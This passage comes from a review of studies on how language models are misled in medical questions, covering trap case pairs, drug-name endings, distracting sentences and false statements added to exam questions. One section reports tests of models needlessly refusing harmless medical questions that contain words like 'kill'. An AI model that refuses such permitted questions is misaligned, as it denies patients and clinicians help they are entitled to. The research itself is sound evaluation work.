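| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9 | 3.2 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
| ECR-Agent (using Qwen3-32B) | 69.5 | 24.2 | 33.8 | 34.8 |

Across the 15 models, the trap rate averaged 49%. A model that always ignored the changed detail would have a rate close to 100%, so the detail affected many answers, but the new diagnosis was often wrong too. Out of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 would get about 543 control cases right. On the trap versions of those cases, it would keep the old diagnosis 282 times, switch to the right one 158 times and give a different wrong diagnosis 103 times.

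The trap rate is misleading on its own because of those other wrong diagnoses. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate of the 15 models but switched correctly less often than GPT-5. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned the usual patterns better, citing the high trap rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final column supports this for Gemini but not for GPT-5, which switched correctly about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B.

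GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the pairs in the checking stage, and at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis in every pair. When the three models had to produce the diagnosis themselves, they kept the old one in 46% to 61% of the pairs whose control case they had solved. Lack of knowledge therefore does not obviously explain the errors, although a model may agree too readily with a diagnosis that someone else proposes.

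Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort three models' errors by what the written reasoning contained, and people checked a subset. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive detail. In the rest, it mentioned the detail but either gave it too little weight or explained it in a way that fit the original diagnosis.

ECR-Agent is a procedure built around Qwen3-32B. It first lists possible diagnoses and separately summarises the patient's findings without reference to any diagnosis. It then searches the medical literature for evidence to distinguish the candidates. Each candidate gains points for findings that match it and loses points for findings that conflict with it or expected findings that are missing. The procedure also uses stored examples and disease summaries, which Chen and colleagues prepared from 853 training cases with GPT-5 as a critic.

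The share of pairs with both answers right doubled, from 11.9% to 24.2%. Most of that gain came from better diagnosis in general, which raised accuracy on the control cases from 40.3% to 69.5%. When the system solved a control case, it also got the altered case right 34.8% of the time, compared with 29.5% for Qwen3-32B alone. The stored examples came from the same source and covered the same 49 diseases as the test, so the gain could be smaller on other data.

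The published audit of the chest pain case also shows how the scoring can go wrong. It counts the lack of a scan against pneumothorax, even though the patient wasn't scanned for an embolism either.

### Questions written to punish memorised patterns

MedEinst makes its traps by automatically editing thousands of cases. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions by hand for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each question in their set, called M-ARC or mARC-QA, uses at least one of three methods.

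- **A familiar cue with a fact that blocks it.** One question pairs an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting, with a patient who has no brain. Anticoagulants and bleeding in the brain often appear together in medical texts, but this patient can't have a brain bleed.
- **Too little information to act.** The usual diagnosis or treatment looks plausible, but the right choice is to find out more first. An option to seek more information appears in 53 of the questions.
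- **A threshold that does not apply.** A laboratory value lies near a well-known cut-off for treatment, and the context makes that cut-off the wrong one for this patient.

Questions were included only if at least two of three physicians thought them reasonable for a new medical school graduate, which makes errors less likely to come from missing knowledge. In one question, the blood pressure reading came from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 recommended rechecking the pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff, a device that does not exist. Rechecking a doubtful reading is normally sensible, and o1 followed that routine in a case where it did not apply.

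Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, all from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians' lead over each of these models was statistically significant.

A third of the physicians' answers were wrong, on questions that a new graduate should handle. Either the traps also mislead doctors or some of the answers marked correct are open to dispute. Kim and colleagues looked at the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine, consistently wrong on eight and inconsistent on three.

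They argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers, so this pattern is evidence against systematic flaws. The argument works for ambiguous questions but not for mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong, a model that reliably gave the right answer would be consistently marked wrong. Their better evidence is that they read the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed and found no systematic flaw.

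Kim and colleagues accept that clinicians are unlikely to meet M-ARC's questions in practice, and that expert review of the content does not prove that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. M-ARC has no control versions of its questions, so it can't show whether a model that correctly asks for more information would stop asking once it had enough.

### M-ARC scores on newer models

Merenda and colleagues included M-ARC in their comparison of 77 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Random guessing scored 23%. Of the 70 smaller open models, 23 scored below that with a plain prompt. The best results came from the larger commercial and open models:

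| | M-ARC (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 |
| OpenAI o3 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 34 |

Of the 77 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored above the physicians' 66%. The comparison is rough because Merenda and colleagues removed the letters from the answer options and had the models write out the full answer. Kim and colleagues also put the questions online, so later models may have been trained on them. Merenda and colleagues checked for this but don't know how many cases their method misses. Still, the rise from about 50% to 78% in about a year suggests that language models can handle questions of this kind.

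Two models scored much lower on M-ARC when told to reason step by step than when they answered directly. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 52.7% to 34.3%, and Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-72B, a medical model, fell from 55.7% to 30.3%. One possible reason is that models choose the option to seek more information more often when they answer directly, which would help on a test where that option is often right.

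*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reran M-ARC on 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025. The mean score was 36.8%, but many of the models are small and open, so the mean is a poor guide to how the strongest models perform.

Their test of answer order is more informative. They ran the questions once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 percentage points apart, but only 2 points apart when the order stayed the same. The gap for GPT-5.1 was 5 points with shuffling and 3 without it, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 5 and 2. The order of the options may therefore account for a difference of a few points on the 100 questions, either between two models or between o3 and the physicians.

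Poor results were not specific to traps in Merenda and colleagues' comparison. The other tests used difficult questions from nine medical question sets, including MedBullets, the source of the angioedema case. Llama-3.3-70B, which chose epinephrine in that case, scored 13.5% on the MedBullets questions, below the 17.2% from guessing. GPT-4o scored 25.8% and o3 scored 70.8%.

A score below chance partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The collection includes only questions that fewer than half of the systems used for selection answered correctly. These questions therefore tend to have wrong options that models often choose, and a model similar to those systems will often score below chance.

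Merenda and colleagues also sorted 150 questions by the type of reasoning required, and every model did poorly on induction (drawing a general rule from particular observations). All 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, so the models may have struggled with that set rather than with induction.

### A cough that began before the drug

A simpler trap depends only on the order of events. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, wrote it as a prompt for chatbots, and *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes the results in detail.

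In this prompt, the model must act as a lung specialist. A woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. At a routine check-up, she forgets to mention the cough, and the doctor finds high blood pressure and prescribes enalapril. The model must work out what triggered the cough and ask questions until it is confident.

Enalapril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of blood pressure drugs well known for causing a dry cough. This link is the cue, and blaming enalapril is the lure. The overriding fact is that she was coughing before she had the prescription. The reader has to infer this from the order of the story and the remark that she forgot to mention the cough.

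Farag tested eight models in September 2025. All eight gave enalapril as the cause of the cough, without any clarifying questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even after noting that the cough began before the first dose. Some models recommended stopping enalapril, which could leave the woman's high blood pressure untreated without curing her cough.

In March 2026 he repeated the test on 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time and Grok 4.20 (beta) was right on some attempts. The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, failed every time.

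Grok answered the question 40 times. Polevikov reports success rates of 2.5% when it took under 33 seconds and 97.5% when it took longer. The two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that they are shares of a single total rather than success rates for two separate groups. They still indicate that nearly all the correct answers were slow. According to Farag, several copies of the model debate the case, and a longer debate is more likely to include a copy that checks the timeline.

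This is an informal test of one case, and its scoring combines two questions, whether enalapril could have triggered the cough (it clearly could not) and what did. Farag's answer is silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn. The weight gain fits that diagnosis, but asthma can also cause a cough, and the prompt does not give enough information to choose between them. A model that rejected enalapril and suspected asthma would have avoided the trap but could still be marked as failing.

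In a control version, the woman would start enalapril a few weeks before her cough began, which would make the drug a plausible cause.

### Altered puzzles, missing answers and an invented organ

Three other designs change something different about a familiar question, and each removes one possible explanation for a model's answers.

In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, a team at Mount Sinai changed one detail in well-known medical ethics puzzles. A typical puzzle is whether doctors may overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. If the story is changed so that the parents agree to the transfusion, a model that still recommends going to court is answering the original puzzle.

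Such a question needs almost no medical knowledge, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a gap in training. Merenda and colleagues, summarising earlier studies of medical reasoning, conclude that even o1 relied on pattern-matching and intuitive answers. However, a famous puzzle is unusually familiar, and an ordinary patient record would bias a model less strongly towards one answer. A model might also treat the changed detail as the user's mistake and answer the familiar version. That would be a poor response to a real case, but it would not mean the model had failed to detect the change.

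Bedi and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) left the case unchanged but replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which became the right choice. A model that has only learned to associate a type of case with a particular answer can no longer find that answer in the list, so to do well it has to reject every remaining option.

Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" separates recognising a familiar answer from judging the alternatives, but it also makes errors harder to interpret. Exam writers often include "none of the above" as filler, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Some questions also ask for the best option available, and one of the remaining options may be defensible after the change. An error could therefore come from a learned tendency to avoid "none of the above" or from a reasonable second choice.

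Warner and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved with more reasoning on all but two benchmarks, one of which was a "none of the above" test from a set called Med-HALT. On MetaMedQA, which also includes "none of the above" options, Merenda and colleagues report 64% for o3, 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 32% for GPT-4o, compared with 18.7% for guessing. Those scores also cover the set's fictional and incomplete questions, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from "none of the above".

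Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, and generated textbooks and multiple-choice questions about it. A model that has never seen the textbooks cannot know any facts about the organ, so if it scores well above chance, it must be using something else, such as the wording of the options or general knowledge of how organs and diseases work. Wang and colleagues look for the same skill in real medical questions with their options-only test.

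The invented organ, the Glianorex, helps show how much of an exam score comes from test-taking skill. It does not measure how often models choose a familiar but wrong answer, because no familiar answers about the Glianorex exist. The test also works only while the textbooks stay out of training data, since a model that has learned them may answer from memory.

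## Single words as cues: drug names, drug descriptions and clinical terms

A familiar case contains many details that point to the same answer, so researchers can't tell from an error how any one word affected the model. The effect of a single word is easier to isolate when researchers can delete or replace it without changing the facts about the patient. The word might describe a drug favourably ("fast-acting"), name a drug ("ampicillin"), or be a medical term used in a non-medical sense, such as the star sign Cancer.

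### Favourable labels

Labels such as "first-line", "fast-acting" and "natural" make a drug sound like a good choice, but some are better reasons to choose it than others. "First-line" means that guidelines usually recommend the drug before its alternatives, which is a sound reason to choose it for a typical patient. "Fast-acting" is a reason to choose a drug when speed matters. "Natural" only describes where a substance comes from and doesn't show that it is safe. The herbal remedy St John's wort, for example, can stop contraceptive pills and some HIV drugs from working. A model can reasonably give some weight to "first-line" or "fast-acting" unless a fact about the patient rules the drug out.

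The main paired tests use other cues. MedEinst relies on familiar cases and MedPIC-Bench on familiar links between drugs and risks. HOB varies the strength of a cue but also changes relevant facts. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a set of 28,800 health questions in 15 languages, comes closer to testing a favourable label. One of its tasks adds a misleading suggestion to a multiple-choice question, such as that many clinicians now regard option A as superior "because of its once-daily dosing". The favourable description is part of a claim about what clinicians prefer, so the task can't separate the effects of the two.

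The insulin question could be adapted to isolate a label. The experiment would need six versions, with the potassium at 2.8 or 4.4 and option A worded in one of three ways:

- "Start rapid-acting insulin at once"
- "Start injectable insulin at once"
- "Start insulin at once"

"Injectable" is a neutral description, so it shows whether adding any word changes the answers. The effect of "rapid-acting" at a potassium of 2.8 is the share of answers choosing option A with that description minus the share with "injectable". If the difference is close to zero and the model still often chooses option A, "rapid-acting" did not mislead it, and the familiar pairing of ketoacidosis with insulin is a more likely cause.

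The same comparison at 4.4 shows whether the label affects the answer when insulin is safe. If "rapid-acting" influenced a model only at 4.4, the effect would be harmless. But if a model already starts insulin on nearly every attempt at 4.4, the label can't raise the rate much further.

Testing one case would not be enough, even with many repeats. If a label raised the rate of choosing the lure from 10% to 15%, a researcher would need about 680 independent answers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Comparing the wordings within the same cases would reduce the number of answers needed.

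The researcher could also move a label between options. "Standard" fits both "start standard insulin treatment" and "start standard potassium replacement". If the word by itself makes a model more likely to choose an answer, the model should choose each option more often when it contains the word.

### What a model infers from a drug's ending

A drug's name can also be a cue. The World Health Organization's naming system gives related drugs a shared ending, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics of the penicillin family. A pharmacist who sees an unfamiliar "-cillin" can reasonably guess that it treats bacterial infections. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how much language models rely on such endings.

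They compared three kinds of name. Ampicillin is a real drug. Dimicillin is an invented one that keeps the real ending and replaces the rest of the name, which the paper calls the stem. Dimiglimto is a nonsense word in which both parts are invented. Ten models received two kinds of question about these names:

- **Multiple choice.** The question was "What is dimicillin?", and the options were the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug".
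- **Open questions.** A typical question was whether dimicillin is effective for a certain condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the answer treated the drug as real.

Models chose the definition that fits the word's ending more often for the invented drugs than for the nonsense words. In multiple choice, this effect was stronger in larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B and two Gemini Flash models, than in models with 7 billion parameters. On the open questions, the medical models Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B often treated even the nonsense words as real drugs. Real drug endings attached to everyday words also misled models, which described "tablecillin" as a medicine.

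Mo and colleagues attached each drug-name ending to ten invented stems and tested the resulting names on two 7B models. Only a few endings produced the effect consistently. Many of the endings with the strongest effect belonged to cancer drugs that block a particular protein.

"Non-existent drug" is the right answer for dimicillin, but a model can't know about every drug approved after its training. Guessing a drug's class from the ending of its name is sensible if the model makes clear that it is guessing. Most answers that accepted an invented or nonsense drug expressed no uncertainty.

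Ghosh and colleagues also tested unfamiliar names, using real drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training. They told the models to decline if they did not know the drug. The commercial models declined far more often than the medical ones, so at least some models can decline when told to.

### Separating the ending from the whole name

A model can answer a question about an invented drug name from its ending alone, but this doesn't show how much models rely on endings for drugs that exist. To measure that, Mo and colleagues made altered versions of 653 real names. In the multiple-choice task, p is the probability that the model assigns to the right definition. The two letters after p show whether the stem and the ending, in that order, are real (R) or invented (N). Ampicillin is RR, dimicillin is NR and dimiglimto is NN. RN names have the real stem and an invented ending.

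Ending score = (pNR − pNN) / (pRR − pNN)

Stem score = (pRN − pNN) / (pRR − pNN)

Whole-name score = (pRR − pNR − pRN + pNN) / (pRR − pNN)

The denominator is the real name's advantage over a nonsense word. The three scores are the shares of that advantage that come from the ending alone, from the stem alone, and only from having both parts together, so they add up to 1. Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of invented parts.

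Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 for the real name, 0.70 when only the ending is real, 0.20 when only the stem is real and 0.10 when neither is. The real name then has an advantage of 0.80 over a name with neither part real. The ending alone raises the probability by 0.60, so the ending score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. The other two scores are 0.125 each.

In the open task, p is the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no", and a "yes" suggests that it treats the drug as real. The table groups the 653 drugs by which score was clearly the largest. For the drugs in the first column, the real name had no reliable advantage over a nonsense word.

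| | No reliable advantage | Ending | Whole name | Stem or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, multiple choice | 384 | 120 | 115 | 34 |
| OLMo-3-7B, open | 334 | 80 | 172 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 250 | 206 | 157 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open | 258 | 110 | 187 | 98 |
| Meditron3-7B, multiple choice | 242 | 204 | 152 | 55 |
| Meditron3-7B, open | 474 | 39 | 97 | 43 |

Among drugs whose real name had a reliable advantage, the name's ending was the main source of that advantage for 45% to 51% of the drugs in multiple choice and 22% to 28% in the open task. The models tested were all small, and the method can't be applied to many commercial models because it needs access to token probabilities.

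Relying on the ending of a drug's name made little difference to scores on the multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-7B gave the highest probability to the right definition in 92.8% of cases for drugs it recognised mainly by their ending, and in 93.2% for those it recognised by the whole name. An exam about drug classes would therefore not show whether a model was relying on the ending or the whole name.

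A drug name's ending can mislead a model when the drug differs from others with the same ending. In the open task, OLMo-3-7B had an ending score of 2.27 for antazoline, an antihistamine. A score above 1 means invented names with the real ending were more convincing to the model than the real name. When asked about antazoline, the model gave the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant that narrows blood vessels. This resembles a trap question in which the ending is the cue and the drug's actual properties are the overriding fact. Mo and colleagues chose the case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such mix-ups happen.

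The ending of a drug name can also point to the safe answer. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, "-cillin" at the end of an unfamiliar drug's name is a good reason to withhold it.

### Changing the model's response to an ending

Mo and colleagues examined the internal calculations of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to find out where the ending affects the answer. As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. They ran the model on a nonsense word, then replaced one of these lists with the corresponding list from a run in which the ending was real. If the answer changed, the replaced numbers must have carried information that the model used.

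Large effects appeared at two positions, the last token of the drug name (in roughly layers 2 to 10) and the last token of the whole prompt (in later layers). This suggests that the model first combines the name's ending with the rest of the name and later uses the result to choose an answer.

A second method searched the early and middle layers for directions, which are combinations of the numbers in a list. Changing the numbers along these directions could make the model more or less likely to treat a name as a member of the drug class. This is evidence that the ending itself affects the answer. A reader would rarely learn this from the models' explanations. In a sample of 70 invented names, Meditron3-7B chose the definition that fits the ending 42 times and mentioned the ending in only two of the explanations for those 42 answers.

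None of these experiments included a patient for whom the drug was dangerous. They show that part of a word can determine how a model identifies a drug, but not that the word can lead the model to recommend a contraindicated drug.

### More text about benefits than about dangers

Whether a favourable word can override a contraindication may depend on how well the model has learned the contraindication. As Qwen2.5 models get larger, they improve much more at identifying what drugs treat than at identifying when drugs are dangerous. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, examined whether the kind of text that models learn from could explain this difference.

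For each of 574 drugs, the researchers took three approved uses and three contraindications from a medical database. They then checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 PubMed abstracts named the diseases involved. They repeated the check on FDA labels, which were available for 472 of the drugs.

| | Uses named (%) | Contraindications named (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 9.8 | 2.43 |
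| PubMed abstracts | 26.3 | 11.4 | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0 | 15.9 | 2.19 |
| FDA labels | 23.7 | 22.9 | 1.05 |

The odds that the text names a fact are the share of facts it names divided by the share it omits. An odds ratio of 2.19 means that these odds are about twice as high for a drug's uses as for its contraindications. Comparing facts within each drug keeps famous drugs with long articles from distorting the result. Half of the PubMed search was for adverse effects and contraindications, so searching for benefits does not alone explain the gap.

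All the percentages are low, partly because the database often lists a specific form of a disease when the text uses only the general name. For example, a label with a warning about myasthenia gravis does not count as a mention of adult-onset myasthenia gravis.

The models similarly knew more about drugs' uses than about their contraindications. On questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%, Qwen2.5-14B scored 49.8% on uses and 27.2% on contraindications. How often a fact appears in text doesn't fully explain the gap. Even on facts mentioned in Wikipedia, the same model scored 84.2% on uses and 40.0% on contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists.

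A model can score low because it abstains rather than because it gives dangerous advice. In a harder test that included "Not enough information to tell" as an option, Granite-3.1-8B scored 58.7% on uses and only 12.8% on contraindications, but it abstained on 67.5% of the contraindication questions.

Rayeed and colleagues also gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage from the drug's FDA label instead of one from Wikipedia and PubMed. Accuracy on contraindications rose from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but fell by 4.9 percentage points when it did not. The label named the condition in 135 questions and did not in 211, so the overall gain was only about 3 points.

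A system also has to search the right part of the label. The "Contraindications" section listed only 2.6% of the database's contraindications, because most of the relevant facts were in the warnings or the sections on specific patient groups. A system that retrieved only that section of the Humalog label would miss the warning about low potassium.

These findings suggest how a benefit word could outweigh a warning. If training text mentions a drug's benefits more often than its dangers, a model may associate the drug more strongly with its benefits. A label such as "fast-acting" or "first-line" would then add to that stronger association, while the patient's details would have to cue the weaker one. Rayeed and colleagues do not test this inference. Their questions never set a benefit against a warning, and they describe the relationship between published text and model accuracy as a correlation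 because developers do not release their exact training data.

The explanation probably doesn't apply to every drug, since models on MedPIC-Bench often kept a familiar warning that no longer applied. Models may choose the lure more often when a contraindication is obscure and be needlessly cautious more often when it is well known. A researcher could test this by sorting paired questions by how often published text mentions each contraindication.

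### Clinical words with a non-clinical meaning

A medical word can affect a model's answer even when it gives no information about the patient. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* using MedDistractQA, which adds distracting sentences to exam questions. For each question, they took a medical term from a wrong option and had GPT-4o write a sentence that used it in a non-clinical sense, such as Cancer the star sign.

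One question describes a six-year-old boy with painful urination and red urine and asks about the features of the virus responsible. The inserted sentence says the patient joked about a mystery novel whose plot was "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". The probable cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose the option with single-stranded DNA and called the joke "a direct clue", even after noting that parvovirus, which this option suggested, is not typically associated with urinary infections.

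The inserted sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2% to 17.8%, depending on the model. The average drop was 3.8% for commercial models, 10.9% for general open models and 10.0% for open medical models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were among the least affected. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may do better, since the more accurate models tended to lose less accuracy.

A second version of the test used the medical term in its clinical sense but applied it to someone other than the patient, such as an aunt's friend with low blood sugar. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, between 1.3% and 17.9%, so the term's non-clinical meaning in the first version was probably not the main cause of the drop. In both versions, the added sentence repeats a term from a wrong option, which may make models more likely to choose that option.

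However, an extra sentence might lower accuracy whatever words it contains. It might also look like a hint, because exam writers seldom include a detail for no reason, and GPT-4o's explanation of the virus question treats the joke as one. A fairer test would include two comparison sentences of the same length, one with no medical term and one with a term from the correct option. If models favor options that repeat words from the question, the second sentence should raise accuracy.

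Whole misleading statements seem to lower accuracy more than single terms do. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), such statements lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% across 11 model configurations, although the questions and models differed from those used to test single terms.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

A word can also make a model too cautious. Models are trained to refuse some requests that contain words like "overdose" or "kill", so a model that reacted to the word alone might refuse to tell a nurse how to treat an overdose or a patient how chemotherapy kills cancer cells. Needless refusal resembles over-application, but the model withholds an answer instead of recommending the cautious option.

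Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models refuse medically appropriate questions that may contain sensitive terms such as "kill cancer cells". Refusals were rare. In the eight languages with the most training text, which include English, the 13 models refused 0% to 4% of the questions. The highest rates were in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, where Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 11%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% and Llama-3.2-3B 7.4%.

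The paper's text describes DeepSeek-R1 as one of the two most overcautious models, but its results table lists refusal rates of only 1% to 2% for that model. The table still supports the conclusion that most of the models rarely refused these questions.

The effect of the alarming words is less clear. The paper's summary of its tasks illustrates needless refusal with a request to explain metformin, a common diabetes drug, but that request contains no alarming word. The test also doesn't pair its questions with versions in neutral language. Asking both how a drug "kills" cancer cells and how it "destroys" them would show whether the word changes the refusal rate. Researchers would also need to grade the answers, because an alarming word can lead a model to give vague or overly cautious advice without refusing.

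### Questions in which every option is a dose

Refusing to choose can also be the right response. Suppose the doctor in the insulin question has decided to start an insulin infusion for the patient with a potassium of 2.8, and the model is asked to choose the best rate from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 units per kilogram an hour. All four are wrong because the patient should not receive insulin yet. The model should say so and recommend replacing potassium first.

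The cue in this question is the request for a rate, which implies that someone has already decided to give the drug. The question therefore has a false premise as well as an overriding fact. A model could fail because it missed the potassium, or because it detected the problem but followed the exam convention that one option must be right.

A test's instructions affect which of these failures it can detect. If a model may reply only with a letter, it has no way to give the right answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain on medical questions when uncertain, and that adding an explicit option to abstain increased safe abstention far more than altering the questions did. Dosing questions would therefore probably produce more failures without such an option than with it. But the option also signals to the model that something may be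 wrong, which a hurried doctor's question would not do.

Free-text answers avoid this problem but are harder to score. A model might give the usual rate and then warn that the potassium must be corrected first. A grader that looked only for a rate would count this as a failure, although the warning could protect the patient. A stricter reader might object that the answer should not have included any rate.

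A dosing question needs a control version too. At a potassium of 4.4, the usual starting rate of 0.1 units per kilogram per hour would be correct, and declining would be over-application. The trap version must also specify that nobody has yet tried to correct the potassium, because otherwise the low rate of 0.05 might be defensible.

*Cancer-Myth* tests how often models correct false premises in 585 expert-checked questions about cancer. No leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the error more than 43% of the time. The questions were designed to be difficult and do not ask models to choose between doses of a contraindicated drug, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for dosing questions.

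## Misleading claims and leading phrasing in the question

A question can also mislead by stating something false or by leaning openly towards one answer. Researchers have tested three kinds of framing, illustrated here with the patient whose potassium is 2.8:

- **Fabricated evidence** is an invented medical fact that supports a wrong option, such as "Insulin is safe at any potassium above 2.5 mmol/l."
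- A **bare assertion** names the wrong option without giving a reason, as in "The correct answer is A."
- A **false premise or leading form** builds an answer into the question itself. "How soon will insulin correct her low potassium?" takes a falsehood for granted, while "She needs insulin now, doesn't she?" only invites agreement.

None of these changes the potassium, so option B is still correct. Unlike them, the cue word "rapid-acting" describes the insulin accurately. A model can avoid being misled by the first two kinds if it rejects a sentence as false, but the original trap question contains no false sentence.

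### One false sentence added to an exam question

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, measured how often one misleading sentence makes a model miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. They took 25,726 questions from five public collections and had a language model discard those in which a misleading statement would not fit naturally. For each of the 10,932 questions left, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one sentence per option, a true one for the right answer and a misleading one for each wrong answer. This produced 48,889 misleading statements. In the main test, the question is followed by one of these misleading statements.

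The test covered seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 11 configurations. Adding the misleading sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that were right without the sentence, 51.5% became wrong with it, and most of these switched to the option the sentence supported. GPT-5.4 at medium effort lost 36.1% of its right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort lost 65.0%, although it had scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the original questions.

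A Gemini model wrote the sentences, so they might have misled another Gemini model more than usual. Zhou and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 rewrite the sentences for 600 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 63.0% of its right answers with the new sentences and 63.8% with the old ones, so the choice of writer made almost no difference.

In a second test, the models saw the sentences for all the options together, including the true one. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no sentences, but 18.7% of the originally right answers became wrong. These losses barely changed the average because the true sentence helped with other questions.

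Zhou and colleagues sorted the statements into five types. The examples below illustrate each type with the insulin question, and the last column gives the average share of right answers lost.

| Type of statement | Illustration | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| False exception or contraindication | "Patients who have vomited must not receive potassium." | 64.1 |
| False threshold | "Insulin is safe at any potassium above 2.5 mmol/l." | 60.9 |
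| Reversed relationship | "Insulin raises the level of potassium in the blood." | 53.4 |
| Reinterpreted finding | "Her healthy kidneys show that her potassium stores are full." | 50.4 |
| Irrelevant detail | "Her sister recovered as soon as insulin was started." | 20.9 |

The first type of misleading claim imitates a fact that should change the answer, such as a contraindication. A model that has learned to change its answer for real contraindications may also do so for invented ones. Adding a false warning against insulin to the control version, where the potassium is 4.4, would probably lead the model to recommend delaying insulin unnecessarily.

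The apparent source of the statement mattered even more than its type. Statements in the style of a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol overturned 69.5% of right answers, and statements with no source overturned 65.2%. The same kinds of claim overturned 18.5% when they came from the patient. Zhou and colleagues swapped the sources among the questions in a subset, and patient claims remained the weakest for all three models they retested, so the difference doesn't come from which questions had a patient as the source.

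Omar and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026) studied source and style on a larger scale, with 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The false claims appeared in real hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, the models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. This is consistent with MedMisBench, where official-sounding statements had a strong effect.

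As Zhou and colleagues describe it, however, the *Lancet* study scored whether a model accepted a false claim and recognised the faulty argument around it, whereas MedMisBench scores the final answer to a medical question. Discharge notes and social media posts differ in topic and length as well as authority, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the source. MedMisBench comes closer to isolating it by swapping sources.

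### How clinicians rated the questions and the harm

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the MedMisBench questions. In 84.3% of them, the reviewers thought the original answer was still clearly the best after the sentence was added. They rated the added sentence as clearly false in only 73.0%. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable responses to a statement that could be true in some hospitals.

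The panel also judged one model answer per question, taken from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these answers, 38.2% were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. Another 46.1% were wrong but carried a lower risk of harm. Most answers had two reviewers, and the 38.2% figure is based on the more severe rating when they disagreed. The figure falls to 20.2% under the strictest count, which requires both reviewers to choose the worst category.

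The share of worst-case answers was higher (44.6%) among the questions with a clearly false sentence, so unclear falsehoods don't explain the harm ratings. But at least 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, while the same three configurations averaged about 57% wrong across all the questions with a misleading sentence. The 38.2% is therefore closer to the share of *wrong* answers that could do serious harm than to the share of all answers that could.

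### Invented evidence and bare assertions compared

Earlier studies had tested fabricated evidence and bare assertions on different questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, put both on the same 8,627 questions, the exam-style part of MedMisBench. Each question appeared in five conditions that differed by at most one sentence after the answer options:

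1. no added sentence
2. false evidence for a wrong option
3. true evidence for the right option
4. a bare assertion that the same wrong option is correct
5. a bare assertion that the right option is correct

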